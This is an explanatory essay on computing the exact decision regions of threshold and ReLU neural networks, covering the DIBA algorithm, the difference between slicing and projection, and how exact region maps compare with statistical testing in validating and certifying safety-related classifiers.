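# Exact decision regions in neural network validation, and how far slicing makes them visible in high dimensions

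## Decision regions and what it means to represent them exactly

A classifier assigns every possible input one answer from a fixed list, such as "spam" or "not spam". When an input consists of n numbers, it is a point in n-dimensional space, and the classifier divides that space according to the answers it gives. A decision region is a connected set of inputs that all receive the same answer, taken as large as possible. One answer can have several separate decision regions. The surface where the answer changes is the decision boundary.

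Researchers usually study these regions by running the network on sample inputs and recording its answers. For some neural networks, they can also compute the regions from the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Melnik and Pollack (1999) published an algorithm for this and argued that only exact analysis shows a network's real strengths and pitfalls. The regions can be plotted directly when a network has two or three inputs, but not when it has ten, so it matters how much of a region one can still see by enclosing it in a box, cutting it up or looking at a flat cross-section.

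### A triangle from three threshold units

A threshold unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and a constant b (the bias), and outputs 1 if the total is at least zero and 0 otherwise. The points where the total is exactly zero, w·x + b = 0, form a line when there are two inputs, a plane when there are three, and in general a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space around it. The unit outputs 1 on one side of the hyperplane and 0 on the other. A threshold network is made of such units.

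Cabrelli, Molter and Shonkwiler, in *A Constructive algorithm to solve “convex recursive deletion” (CoRD) classification problems*, illustrate the geometry with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and three threshold units:

- h₁ = 1 when −x₁ − x₂ + 1 ≥ 0
- h₂ = 1 when x₂ ≥ 0
- h₃ = 1 when x₁ ≥ 0

An output unit then computes h₁ + h₂ + h₃ − 3. This total reaches zero only when all three hidden units (the units between input and output) output 1, so the network outputs 1 only in the triangle where the three half-planes overlap. The input (0.2, 0.3) satisfies all three conditions, so the network outputs 1. At (0.8, 0.5), the first hidden unit's total is −0.3, so h₁ = 0, the output unit's total is −1, and the network outputs 0.

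There are two standard ways to write the triangle down. The first is a list of inequalities: x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, −x₂ ≤ 0 and −x₁ ≤ 0. If the matrix A holds the coefficients in its rows (1, 1), (0, −1) and (−1, 0), and the vector b = (1, 0, 0) holds the right-hand sides, the list shortens to Ax ≤ b. (This b is unrelated to a unit's bias.) The second is a list of corners, or vertices: (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The triangle consists of all weighted averages of these vertices. For instance, the point (0.2, 0.3) is 0.5 times the first vertex plus 0.2 times the second plus 0.3 times the third.

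We can find the vertices from the inequalities by solving the equations of the boundary lines two at a time and discarding any crossing that violates the remaining inequality. Here we keep all three crossings. With n inputs, we solve the equations of n hyperplanes at a time.

The triangle is a polytope, a bounded shape with flat faces. Polytopes are convex unless stated otherwise, so the straight line between any two points in the shape stays inside it. A facet is a flat face with one dimension fewer than the polytope, such as an edge of the triangle or a square side of a cube. Each facet corresponds to one necessary inequality in the polytope's description.

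Whether inequalities or vertices describe a region better depends on the task, and the two descriptions can differ greatly in size. A cube in 20 dimensions needs 40 inequalities but has 1,048,576 vertices. Robinson, Rasheed and San (2019), in *Dissecting Deep Neural Networks*, use inequalities, which make it easy to test whether a point lies inside a region. But redundant inequalities accumulate, and removing them requires solving a small optimisation problem for each hyperplane. *Algorithmic Determination of the Combinatorial Structure of the Linear Regions* (2022) uses vertices because it is numerically unstable to check whether regions share a low-dimensional face by intersecting them in inequality form.

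A vertex list also makes it easy to summarize a region by its outer box, the smallest hyper-rectangle that contains it. A hyper-rectangle is a box with sides parallel to the input axes, so it has a lower and an upper limit for each input. For the outer box, these limits are the smallest and largest values of each coordinate among the vertices. The triangle's outer box is the unit square, which has twice the triangle's area. An inner box lies wholly inside the region. The largest one in the triangle runs from 0 to 0.5 on both axes and covers half the triangle's area.

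### Holes and separate pieces

The rest of the plane, where the triangle network answers 0, is also a decision region, and it is not convex. The points (−0.5, 0.25) and (1.5, 0.25) both get the answer 0, but the point halfway between them, (0.5, 0.25), lies in the triangle. The region also has a hole, so a loop drawn around the triangle cannot shrink to a point without crossing the triangle.

The same hidden units can produce a decision region in separate pieces if the output unit changes. The three lines cut the plane into seven cells, each with its own pattern of hidden outputs. (The eighth pattern, all zeros, is impossible because it would require two negative inputs with a sum above 1.) If the output unit computes 1 − h₁ − h₂ − h₃, it outputs 1 when at most one hidden unit does. The network then outputs 1 in three wedges, one pointing away from each corner of the triangle, and every path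 between two wedges passes through inputs where it outputs 0. The triangle and the three cells along its edges form the region where the output is 0, a single star-shaped region that is again not convex.

Much more complicated shapes are possible. Cabrelli and colleagues show how to set the weights for nested regions. One example, a triangle with a square cut out of it and a smaller triangle put back inside the square, takes six hidden units. *Some results on the exact realisation of decision regions using feed-forward networks* (Gibson, 1994) shows that, with some well-characterised exceptions, a threshold network with one hidden layer can reproduce any finite set of bounded polygons exactly if their bounding lines are in general position (that is, with no special coincidences in how the lines are arranged).

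Narrow networks have more restricted decision regions. Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein (2018), in *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions*, proved that the inputs assigned to each class form one connected piece if no layer is wider than the one before it, counting the inputs as the first layer. The theorem assumes weight matrices of full rank, which excludes cases such as parallel hyperplanes, and activation functions that are continuous, strictly increasing and unbounded in both directions. Their counterexamples show that the result can fail with just one extra unit. The theorem does not cover the widely used ReLU, which is constant for negative inputs.

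### ReLU units and linear regions

A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, outputs the larger of zero and w·x + b. The hyperplane w·x + b = 0 separates the inputs where the unit outputs zero from those where it outputs w·x + b. On any set of inputs where no unit switches from one output to the other, a ReLU network computes a single affine function, meaning a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. A set of inputs on which the network computes a single affine function is called a linear region.

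If we replace the three threshold units in the example with ReLU units that have the same weights, and add their outputs to get a number s, then s has a different formula in each cell.

| Part of the plane | Active units | s |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the triangle | 1, 2, 3 | 1 |
| Beyond the slanted edge | 2, 3 | x₁ + x₂ |
| Below the bottom edge | 1, 3 | 1 − x₂ |
| Left of the left edge | 1, 2 | 1 − x₁ |
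| Beyond the corner (0, 0) | 1 | 1 − x₁ − x₂ |
| Beyond the corner (0, 1) | 2 | x₂ |
| Beyond the corner (1, 0) | 3 | x₁ |

Suppose the network answers 1 when s is below 2. The decision region is then a hexagon with vertices (2, 0), (0, 2), (−1, 2), (−1, 0), (0, −1) and (2, −1). It contains the whole triangle and part of each of the other six linear regions. Each of those six regions contains one side of the hexagon, and the boundary bends exactly where it crosses the line of a hidden unit. In a threshold network, by contrast, the boundary always runs along the hidden units' hyperplanes.

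So counting linear regions does not give the number of decision regions, and neither does counting boundary pieces. The example has seven linear regions but two decision regions, including the one outside the hexagon. Piwek, Klukowski and Hu (2023), in *Exact Count of Boundary Pieces of ReLU Classifiers*, define the boundary as the set where the network's output function f equals zero; in the example, f is 2 − s. Multiplying f by a positive constant changes every affine function in the network's description but does not move the boundary. They found that the number of boundary pieces during training was largely independent of the total number of linear pieces.

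Even "linear region" has no agreed definition. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) identifies six non-equivalent definitions in the literature. Its small example network with two inputs has three to seven linear regions, depending on whether neighbouring sets on which the network computes the same affine function count separately and whether sets without any area count.

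An exact representation is a description of the decision regions, computed from the network's weights and correct up to numerical precision. For a threshold network, it can be a list of polytopes or of their edges and vertices; for a ReLU network, it can be a list of linear regions with the part of each that gets a particular answer. Melnik and Pollack (2000), in *Exact representations from feed-forward networks*, distinguish their method from most other network analysis, which is approximate. The qualification about precision is needed because computers round numbers. Humayun (2022), in *Exact Visualization of Deep Neural Network Geometry and Decision Boundary*, applies it to points that otherwise provably lie on the boundary. Exactness concerns only how well the description matches the network, so a badly trained network can have an exact representation even though its regions are in the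 wrong places.

Sampling can provide evidence about decision regions without representing them exactly. Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, looked for holes in the regions of six networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They joined four images with the same predicted label into a loop that kept the label, then tried to fill the loop with a surface that also kept it. All 6,000 attempts succeeded at a resolution of half a grey level per pixel. This is good evidence that the loops they tried don't enclose holes, but they checked labels only at sampled points, and a different loop might still enclose one. An exact representation would show whether the regions have holes, if one could be computed for networks of that size.

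### Slicing and projection

The operations that make a high-dimensional region viewable have names that are easy to confuse. A ball of radius 1, centred at the origin of three-dimensional space, is enough to show how they differ.

Melnik and Pollack use "slicing" to mean hyper-rectangle slicing, which cuts a region into full-dimensional pieces along the input axes and puts a box around each piece. The pieces together still make up the whole region. Cutting the ball through the middle of every axis yields eight pieces, each in a box of side 1. The boxes have a total volume of 8, the same as the single outer box, although the ball's volume is only about 4.19. Dividing each axis into four equal lengths yields 64 pieces, and the total volume of their boxes drops to about 5.68. Finer cuts give higher resolution but require more boxes.

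A planar slice shows only the part of the input space that lies on a chosen two-dimensional plane. The plane x₃ = 0 shows the unit ball as a disc of radius 1. At x₃ = 0.8 the disc has radius 0.6, and at x₃ = 1.2 the slice is empty. A slice through a cube can be a square or a regular hexagon, depending on the plane's orientation. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Nonlinear Implicit Bias via Region Counts in Input Space*, point out that two points in one connected region can be disconnected on a slice, much as a cut across both arms of a horseshoe leaves two separate patches.

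Projection flattens the whole region onto the plane. Dropping the coordinate x₃ turns the ball into a disc of radius 1. If the ball has an empty core of radius 0.5, its projection is still a full disc, but the slice at x₃ = 0 is a ring.

Planar slicing is nonetheless related to projection, and Bewley and Lawry (2020) describe a slice as the limit of a projection. In *TRIPLETREE*, they use both to view a decision tree's hyper-rectangles in the eight-dimensional state space of a simulated lunar lander. Projecting only the layer between two bounds gives the slice in the limit as the bounds meet. For example, the layer of the ball between x₃ = 0.6 and x₃ = 0.8 projects to a disc of radius 0.8, and as the lower bound rises to 0.8, the disc shrinks to the slice's radius of 0.6.

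### Validation and verification

Validating a network means establishing that it is fit for its intended use, while verifying it means proving that it satisfies a stated property. For example, *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (Vincent and Schwager, 2022) enumerates a ReLU network's polyhedral regions to check whether a control system can reach an unsafe state. For the threshold network with the triangle, we can verify that every input with both coordinates between 0 and 0.5 gets the answer 1, because the four corners of that square lie in the triangle and the triangle is convex. Validating the network would also require knowing what the two inputs measure, which values will occur in use, and whether the answer ought to change along the triangle's three sides.

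## Why validation might need the whole decision region

Analysts usually validate a network by running it on a set of test inputs and comparing its answers with the correct ones. A test set is finite, but the network gives an answer at every point of its input space, including points far from its training data. A network with a good test score can therefore still be wrong anywhere between or beyond the tested points. An exact representation addresses this problem because its complete list of regions covers every input within the bounds the analyst chooses.

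The gap grows quickly with the number of inputs. Suppose a network with ten inputs fails only when each input lies in a particular tenth of its range. The failures fill one ten-billionth of the input space, and 10,000 test points chosen uniformly at random would have about a one-in-a-million chance of hitting one. Even if the failures spanned half the range of every input, they would fill less than a thousandth of the space.

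Melnik and Pollack ask three questions about a network that seems to do its task perfectly: what it has learned about its training data, whether it generalises consistently to inputs outside that data, and for which inputs it is untrustworthy. A test score gives only weak evidence on all three. For instance, failed tests identify some untrustworthy inputs, but they don't show how far the untrustworthy region extends around them.

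### A circle with stray regions

In an example with only two inputs, Melnik and Pollack trained a network with 80 hidden units to separate the points inside a circle of radius 1 around the origin from the points outside it, then computed its decision regions. Near the origin they found a many-sided shape close to the circle. They could see where it deviated from the true circle and how the network misclassified some training points. When they zoomed out, they found more regions where the network classified points as inside the circle, all at a distance of at least 50 from the region at the origin.

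Testing only near the circle cannot reveal these stray regions. If the test points come from a square that runs from −2 to 2 on both axes, none of them can land 50 units away. A square that runs from −100 to 100 would reach that far, but the circle would cover less than 0.008% of it, so a network that labelled every point "outside" would score over 99.99%. On average, fewer than one of 10,000 random test points would fall inside the circle.

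The exact method avoids this trade-off because it computes where the hidden units' lines cross instead of sampling the area between them. But the user still has to supply bounds on the input space. With bounds of −10 and 10, the method would have missed the stray regions, as the test did.

Melnik and Pollack trained the network with sigmoid units, whose output rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as the weighted total increases, but treated them as threshold units when computing the regions. At a total of 5, a sigmoid unit outputs 0.993 and a threshold unit outputs 1, so the switch hardly matters. At a total of 0.1, the outputs are 0.525 and 1. The two versions can therefore disagree near the hidden units' lines, and small differences across 80 units can add up. The plotted regions are exact only for the threshold version. Some of the misclassified training points may come from the switch rather than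 the training, and the stray regions might look different in the sigmoid network.

### A ball-throwing network and its analytical solution

Melnik and Pollack trained another network, with 40 hidden units, to predict whether a thrown ball will hit a target. It had three inputs: the throwing angle, the initial velocity and the distance to the target. It got 87% of its training cases right. They could still plot the decision region in three dimensions, and they compared it with the analytical solution derived from the physics. They concluded that the network had captured the gist of the solution but might miss a few shots.

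The simplest version of the problem shows roughly what the right region looks like. Without air resistance, a ball that lands at the height from which it was thrown travels v² sin(2θ)/g, where v is the velocity, θ the angle and g the acceleration due to gravity. At 10 metres per second, a throw at 45° travels 10.2 metres, and throws at 30° and 60° both travel 8.8 metres. The successful throws therefore form a curved layer in the three-dimensional input space, and its thickness depends on the size of the target. A threshold network has to approximate this layer with flat pieces.

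Many different approximations could produce the 87%. One network might fail on steep throws, another on long ones, and a third might reproduce the whole layer but make it slightly too thin. These faults would affect users of the network differently, and comparing the two regions would distinguish them.

### What a run of tests without failures can establish

Many people who test AI systems would say that validation needs to establish how often a system fails in use, not where it fails. In *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, Wiesbrock (2026) argues that AI systems will always make some mistakes, so a single misclassification does not show that a system is defective. Users may well be satisfied with a system that makes one mistake in 10,000 cases. He treats each test as a random trial that the system either passes or fails, so he can calculate what a series of tests establishes.

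Suppose the network fails with probability p on an input drawn at random from those it will meet in use. The probability that it passes n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, such a run is unlikely. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which the run would have a probability of only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so the bound is about 3/n. After 10,000 tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.0003, or one in 3,300. One failure would raise the bound to about 4.7/n, or 0.00047.

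This bound doesn't depend on the network's size or the number of its inputs, so it is as valid for an image classifier with 150,000 inputs as for the ball-throwing network. That is a great advantage over exact methods. But showing that a network fails less than once in a million cases takes about three million tests without a failure. A bound of 0.0003 still allows 300 failures a day if the network handles a million inputs a day.

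The bound holds only if the test inputs are independent and come from the same distribution as the inputs in use. Wiesbrock gives the example of a system that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs, with a promised accuracy of 90%. A tester will measure 94% with 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86% with 100 cats and 900 dogs. With Germany's actual ratio of about four cats to three dogs, the accuracy is 90.7%, so a tester who used mostly dogs would reject the system even though its accuracy in use is above the promised 90%.

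Independence can fail as well. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays. Its developers had split 112,120 images at random into training and validation sets, but the images came from only 30,805 patients, so many patients appeared in both sets. The network could recognise features of individual patients. When the developers put each patient's images in only one set, its measured performance fell.

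Schweighofer and colleagues nonetheless base certification on statistical tests. Their white paper describes the approach of the certification company TÜV AUSTRIA, which requires a defined application domain, minimum performance requirements, and a statistical test on independent samples from that domain. In one example, the required accuracy is 90%. A system that gets 94 of 100 test cases right does not pass, because a system with an accuracy of exactly 90% would do at least that well 11.7% of the time. With 188 of 200 right, which is also 94%, the probability falls to 3.2% and the system passes.

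An overall failure rate can also hide where the failures are. If 80% of the metal parts from a factory are blue and the rest are red, an inspection system that judges every blue part correctly and every red part wrongly has an accuracy of 80%. Schweighofer and colleagues use this example to show why the sampling strategy matters, because the same system would have an accuracy of only 50% on a sample with equal numbers of both colours. Testers can find such a pattern if they think to separate the parts by colour. A map of the decision regions could reveal patterns that nobody thought to test for, at least when people can tell what the inputs mean.

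### Errors far from any real input

One objection to mapping the whole decision region is that an error may lie where no real input falls. Melnik and Pollack count the stray regions of the circle network as errors only if that part of the input space is of interest. If a device supplies the two coordinates and cannot produce values beyond 2, the stray regions are harmless. With images, the objection applies to almost the whole input space. Most combinations of pixel values look like noise, and a classifier that must choose between "cat" and "dog" has no right answer for them.

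I think the objection is sound if we know where the real inputs lie, but their location can change. Schweighofer and colleagues mention industrial inspection models that failed when their users changed the system's configuration. They also point out that the written definition of an application domain cannot be fully formalised, so people have to interpret it. For inputs outside the domain, they require a detector and a fallback procedure. A reliable detector would make a map of the outlying regions unnecessary, but the detector itself would need validation.

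Attackers are another reason to care about rare inputs. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, to make a network answer wrongly. Such inputs may almost never occur in ordinary use, so a random test will miss them and the 3/n bound will hardly reflect them, but an attacker searches for them deliberately. Some lie very close to real inputs, so an analysis restricted to the neighbourhood of the data would still have to include them.

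An early medical study gives some evidence on whether distance from the training data predicts errors. In *A Data Visualization Method*, Vaughn, Taylor and colleagues (2002) examined a network that sorted patients with low back pain into three diagnostic categories. It had 48 binary inputs and five hidden units. It classified 99% of its 97 training cases correctly, but only 77% of 99 test cases.

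The five hidden units divide the input space into at most 32 cells, according to whether each unit's output is at least 0.5. The training cases occupied 12 of these cells. Vaughn and colleagues defined the network's "knowledge bounds" as the cells that contained correctly classified training cases, and the software warned surgeons when a new patient fell outside them. Running a case through the network identifies its cell, so neither step required computing the cells' shapes.

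Only three test cases fell in cells that contained no training cases, and the network classified two of them correctly. The other 22 errors were all in cells with training cases, so the warning would have caught one error out of 23. The number of training cases in a cell may have been more informative. In the most populated cell for each diagnosis, the network got 51 of 62 test cases right (82%), compared with 23 of 34 (68%) in the other cells with training cases. But with so few patients, the difference could be due to chance.

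These results support the objection. Nearly all the new patients resembled the training cases by this measure, and the network still misdiagnosed almost a quarter of them. Looking for strange behaviour in the 17 cells that no patient reached would not have helped with those errors. A finer map of the occupied cells might have helped, but only if someone knew the right diagnosis for each part.

### Judging a region against a reference

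A decision region shows what a network does, but checking whether the network is right requires a reference that gives the correct answer throughout the region. For the circle and the ball-throwing task, an equation provides that reference. Most image tasks have no such equation. For example, nobody can write down which combinations of pixel values show a cat. People can label individual images, but this gives the correct answer only at single points. Even if they had the exact region that a network classifies as "cat", they would have to check images sampled from it, which is again testing with a finite sample.

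In software testing, the oracle problem is the difficulty of knowing the right output for a given input. According to Wiesbrock, testers often address it with metamorphic testing, which checks whether the outputs for related inputs relate to each other as they should. For example, mirroring a photograph of a cat should not change its label. This makes more tests possible, but a network that labels both the photograph and its mirror image "dog" would pass.

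Statistical testing also needs correct answers, but only for the inputs in the test set. This is a much weaker requirement than a reference for the whole input space, and it explains much of the method's appeal for images.

In aircraft collision avoidance, a safety-related task, large reference tables list the best advisory, such as a turn or a climb, for each situation on a grid. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) trained networks to replace these tables in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*. The horizontal system has 40 networks with 53,792 grid points each, and the vertical system has nine with 4,053,465 each. Because the grid is finite, they could check every point. The networks agreed with the tables at 99.65% of the points for the horizontal system and 97.77% for the vertical one, so they gave about 7,500 and 814,000 wrong advisories.

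Christensen and colleagues store the correct advisories for those points in a smaller table, which the system checks before it uses the network. The combined system therefore matches the reference at every grid point. Real situations usually fall between grid points, and the system rounds them to the nearest one, whereas the original systems interpolated. Rounding makes the system's answers there predictable but does not guarantee that they are correct. An exact map of the networks' regions would not show whether they are correct either, unless the reference also covered the space between the points.

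Even without a full reference, the shape of the regions can give reason to doubt a network. Melnik and Pollack doubted that their network for predicting the direction of a stock index would generalise, because it had many small, irregular regions. A stated property, such as a rule that no aircraft should turn towards another, can also serve as a partial reference, and a proof can check whether the network satisfies it for every input the property covers.

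### Recent views on whether test data suffice

Several researchers have recently argued that tests alone are not enough for safety-related networks. Christensen and colleagues write that no finite test set can certify correctness across a complete input space. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) applies the same reasoning to training. Standard loss functions, which measure training error, evaluate a network at finitely many points and so cannot provide safety guarantees. The paper's method instead propagates whole sets of inputs through the network and computes enclosures that contain all possible outputs. Because an enclosure can be larger than the true set of outputs, the method can cover every input without an exact representation.

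The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) finds that researchers still lack measures of whether a set of tests for a deep network is adequate. It also finds that formal guarantees are generally difficult to obtain, because the methods scale poorly and need assumptions about the network's operating environment.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for more evidence than a test score, but it does not ask for exact decision regions in its published questions. In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) suggests asking whether the validation evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, whether the data are representative, and how developers verified that the model generalises and is robust. It also suggests asking how operators will detect declining performance and changes in the data after deployment. The amount of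 evidence should depend on the safety risk and how much people rely on the system.

According to Christensen and colleagues, EASA's more detailed guidance is where it asks developers for a numerical bound on how much worse a network may perform on new data than on its training data. EASA acknowledges there that bounds from statistical learning theory are usually too loose for large networks. Christensen and colleagues meet this objective by checking every grid point, which they can do because the input space has only three or four dimensions and they have already divided it into a grid.

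## Extracting decision regions from threshold networks

Melnik and Pollack computed the regions of the circle and ball-throwing networks with their Decision Intersection Boundary Algorithm (DIBA). The algorithm takes the weights of a threshold network and the bounds of its input space, and returns the line segments that outline the decision regions, each given as a pair of end points. These segments are the sides of polygons if the network has two inputs, and the edges of solid shapes if it has three. DIBA first lists every point and segment that could belong to an outline, then tests which of them do.

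### Where a threshold network can change its answer

The list of candidates is finite because a threshold network's output can change only on the hyperplanes of its first hidden layer, however many layers follow. The units in that layer turn the input into a string of zeros and ones. Brightwell, Kenyon and Paugam-Moisy point out in *Multilayer neural networks* that the later layers therefore compute a Boolean function, one whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1. No first-layer unit switches within a cell, so the later layers receive the same string and produce the same output throughout it.

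Khalife, Cheng and Basu (2021), in *Neural Networks with Linear Threshold Activations*, prove layer by layer that the borders of the decision regions lie on the hyperplanes of the first hidden layer. Suppose the units of one layer output 1 on the sets Y₁, Y₂ and Y₃. The output of a unit in the next layer depends only on which of these sets contain the input. It therefore outputs 1 on a union of pieces such as "in Y₁ and Y₃ but not in Y₂", whose border can only run along the borders of the three sets. Repeating the argument leads back to the first hidden layer, where the sets are half-spaces bounded by the units' hyperplanes.

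Extra layers do affect which cells can share an output. Suppose a network with two inputs should output 1 in the top right and bottom left quadrants of the plane and 0 in the other two. When the input crosses the line x₁ = 0 from left to right, the output must change from 0 to 1 in the upper half and from 1 to 0 in the lower half. A network with one hidden layer can't do this, because the unit for that line changes the output unit's weighted sum by the same amount in both halves. Brightwell and colleagues give this pattern as an example that needs two hidden layers. Two are enough for any assignment of outputs to cells.

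### Listing the candidates

DIBA finds the candidates recursively, by reducing the problem to smaller problems of the same kind. It takes one hidden unit's hyperplane and projects the others onto it, keeping only their intersections with it. With three inputs, these intersections are lines on the chosen plane. DIBA then picks one of these lines and finds the points where the others cross it. These points are the candidate vertices, and the segments between neighbouring points are the candidate edges.

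The triangle network has only two inputs, so a single step is enough. Let the bounds be −2 and 2 for both inputs, and start with the first hidden unit, whose line is x₁ + x₂ = 1. On this line x₂ equals 1 − x₁, so x₁ alone identifies each point. The second unit's line, x₂ = 0, becomes 1 − x₁ = 0, which is the point (1, 0). The third unit's line, x₁ = 0, becomes the point (0, 1). The bounds cut the line off at (−1, 2) and (2, −1), which leaves three segments:

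- from (−1, 2) to (0, 1)
- from (0, 1) to (1, 0)
- from (1, 0) to (2, −1)

The other two lines also have three segments each, and they cross each other at (0, 0). In total there are three candidate vertices and nine candidate edges.

### Testing the candidates

A segment belongs to an outline only if the network's output differs between its two sides. Between (0, 1) and (1, 0), the second and third hidden units both output 1. The output unit computes h₁ + h₂ + h₃ − 3, so its total is 0 where h₁ = 1 and −1 where h₁ = 0. The network's output changes from 1 to 0 across the segment, so DIBA keeps it. Between (1, 0) and (2, −1), h₂ is 0 and h₃ is 1, so the total is −1 on one side and −2 on the other. The network outputs 0 on both sides, so DIBA discards the segment. It discards the segment from (−1, 2) to (0, 1) for the same reason. DIBA also keeps only the middle segment of each of the other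 lines, and the three remaining segments are the sides of the triangle.

Several hyperplanes meet at a vertex, and DIBA requires each of them to be a decision boundary somewhere nearby. The lines of the first two hidden units cross at (1, 0), where h₃ = 1. Near this point, the network outputs 1 only if h₁ and h₂ are both 1. The output therefore changes across the first line where h₂ = 1 and across the second line where h₁ = 1, so (1, 0) is a corner of the region.

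If the output unit ignored h₂ and computed h₁ + h₃ − 2, the answer would still change across the first line but never across the second. The boundary would run straight through (1, 0), so DIBA would not count the point as a vertex.

The same test works in higher dimensions, but each check takes longer because there are more cells to compare. With d inputs, d hyperplanes meet at a typical vertex and divide its surroundings into 2ᵈ cells, so two inputs give four cells and four inputs give 16.

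Only the test uses the output unit's weights, so changing them leaves the nine candidate edges the same. If the output unit computes 1 − h₁ − h₂ − h₃, as in the example with three wedges, the test now rejects the sides of the triangle and keeps the other six segments, which outline the wedges up to the bounds. Adding more hidden layers would make the test's calculation longer but would add no new candidates.

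### How the cost grows

If the hyperplanes are in general position, any d of them meet at one point. A network with n hidden units and d inputs therefore has up to C(n, d) candidate vertices, the number of ways to choose d hyperplanes from n. Any d − 1 of the hyperplanes meet in a line, and the remaining n − d + 1 cut that line into n − d + 2 segments. This gives the following maximum counts for the triangle and four of Melnik and Pollack's networks, including two they trained to recognise the inside of a sphere in three and four dimensions.

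| Network | Hidden units | Inputs | Candidate vertices | Candidate edges | Cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| Circle | 80 | 2 | 3,160 | 6,400 | 3,241 |
| Ball throwing | 40 | 3 | 9,880 | 30,420 | 10,701 |
| Sphere | 100 | 3 | 161,700 | 490,050 | 166,751 |
| Four-dimensional sphere | 100 | 4 | 3,921,225 | 15,846,600 | 4,087,976 |

The actual numbers can be lower, because some hyperplanes may be parallel and some crossings may lie outside the bounds.

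*On the number of response regions of deep feed forward networks* (2013) derives the number of cells for two inputs by adding one line at a time. A new line crosses all m existing lines, which divide it into m + 1 pieces. Each piece splits one cell in two, adding m + 1 cells in total. Starting from the undivided plane, this gives C(m, 2) + m + 1 cells for m lines. The circle network therefore has 3,241 cells, far fewer than the 2⁸⁰ (about 10²⁴) lists of zeros and ones that its 80 units could produce if their lines did not restrict them.

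Melnik and Pollack analysed each of their example networks in less than ten seconds on a Pentium II, a late-1990s processor. Even a much larger hidden layer would be manageable with few inputs. Doubling the circle network's hidden units to 160 would raise the number of candidate vertices only about fourfold, to 12,720.

The number of inputs is a much greater obstacle. With 100 hidden units, ten inputs give about 1.7 × 10¹³ candidate vertices, and 20 inputs give about 5.4 × 10²⁰. At a billion vertices per second, testing the network with 20 inputs would take about 17,000 years. Melnik and Pollack note that other algorithms for constructing arrangements of hyperplanes have the same exponential complexity in the number of dimensions.

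### A small network with exponentially many regions

DIBA visits every crossing, including the many that contain no decision boundary. An algorithm that skipped those could be much faster if networks could have only a few simple decision regions, but Melnik and Pollack construct networks with exponentially many by adding one input at a time.

For example, suppose a network has a single input x and four hidden units that switch from 0 to 1 at x = 1, 2, 3 and 4, with output weights of +1, −1, +1 and −1. The weighted sum s is 0 when x is below 1, 1 from x = 1 up to 2, 0 from 2 up to 3, 1 from 3 up to 4, and 0 from 4 onwards. If the network outputs 1 when s is at least 1 and 0 otherwise, it outputs 0 on three separate intervals.

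We can add a second input with four hidden units of its own and the same pattern of weights. The network outputs 1 when the two sums add up to at least 1, so it outputs 0 only where both sums are 0. Each sum is 0 on three intervals, so if the bounds are 0 and 5, the network outputs 0 on nine separate squares and 1 everywhere around them.

Each additional input requires four more hidden units and triples the number of regions. With d inputs, 4d hidden units produce 3ᵈ separate boxes, each with 2ᵈ corners if we count the bounds as sides. For example, 40 hidden units produce 59,049 boxes with 1,024 corners each for ten inputs, and 80 hidden units produce almost 3.5 billion boxes for 20 inputs.

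Any algorithm that lists the regions needs at least enough time to write the list, so none can be fast on every network. In their 2000 paper, Melnik and Pollack prove lower bounds for any algorithm that extracts decision regions from arbitrary neural networks. Under a worst-case bound, an algorithm may still be fast on networks with few regions. The bound also depends on how the algorithm must describe the regions. In the example with ten inputs, we can describe all 59,049 boxes by naming three intervals for each input, so a long list of regions can have a short description. A trained network is unlikely to be so regular.

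Dividing the input space into a few polyhedral pieces, on the other hand, never requires a very large network. Khalife and colleagues prove that a threshold network with at most p(p + 1)/2 + 1 hidden units can compute any function that is constant on each of p polyhedral pieces, except possibly on a set of zero volume. Ten pieces require at most 56 units in two hidden layers, whatever the number of inputs.

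### Whether training finds the nine regions

The construction shows what a network can do with hand-chosen weights. To find out whether training would produce similar weights, Melnik and Pollack trained 200 networks, each with eight hidden units, on the nine-region pattern. Each network started with random weights between −2 and 2 and made 300 passes through a training sample of 1,000 points. They used backpropagation, which repeatedly adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the error.

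None of the 200 networks learned the nine regions. The best one started with two and ended with six. During its training, only one of the output unit's weights changed sign, and that weight had started closest to zero. Melnik and Pollack concluded that the network's initial weights had predisposed it to this result.

Melnik and Pollack explain the failure by distinguishing two ways a network can generalise. One is proximity, where nearby points fall in the same decision region and so get the same answer. Training can achieve this gradually, by pulling a hyperplane towards one group of points and away from another. The other is face sharing, where a single hyperplane forms a side of several regions. In the nine-region pattern, each of the eight lines has to form a side of three squares. They suspect that small weight adjustments are poorly suited to finding such combinations.

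This is some evidence that trained networks have far fewer regions than the worst case allows, which would help extraction. But the experiment used one pattern and one training method, and the networks had no spare hidden units. Larger networks might have learned the pattern easily. Melnik and Pollack's films of networks during training are further evidence, though. The networks in the films learned a sphere, a cylinder or three separate spheres reasonably well, but Melnik and Pollack say that training more often produces unsuitable regions or none at all.

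### Sigmoid networks analysed as threshold networks

Some of those missing regions may instead come from replacing sigmoid units with threshold units. Like the circle network, the other examples used sigmoid units during training, because backpropagation needs units whose output responds to small changes in the weights, and a threshold unit's output stays constant until it jumps. DIBA's regions are therefore exact only for the threshold versions.

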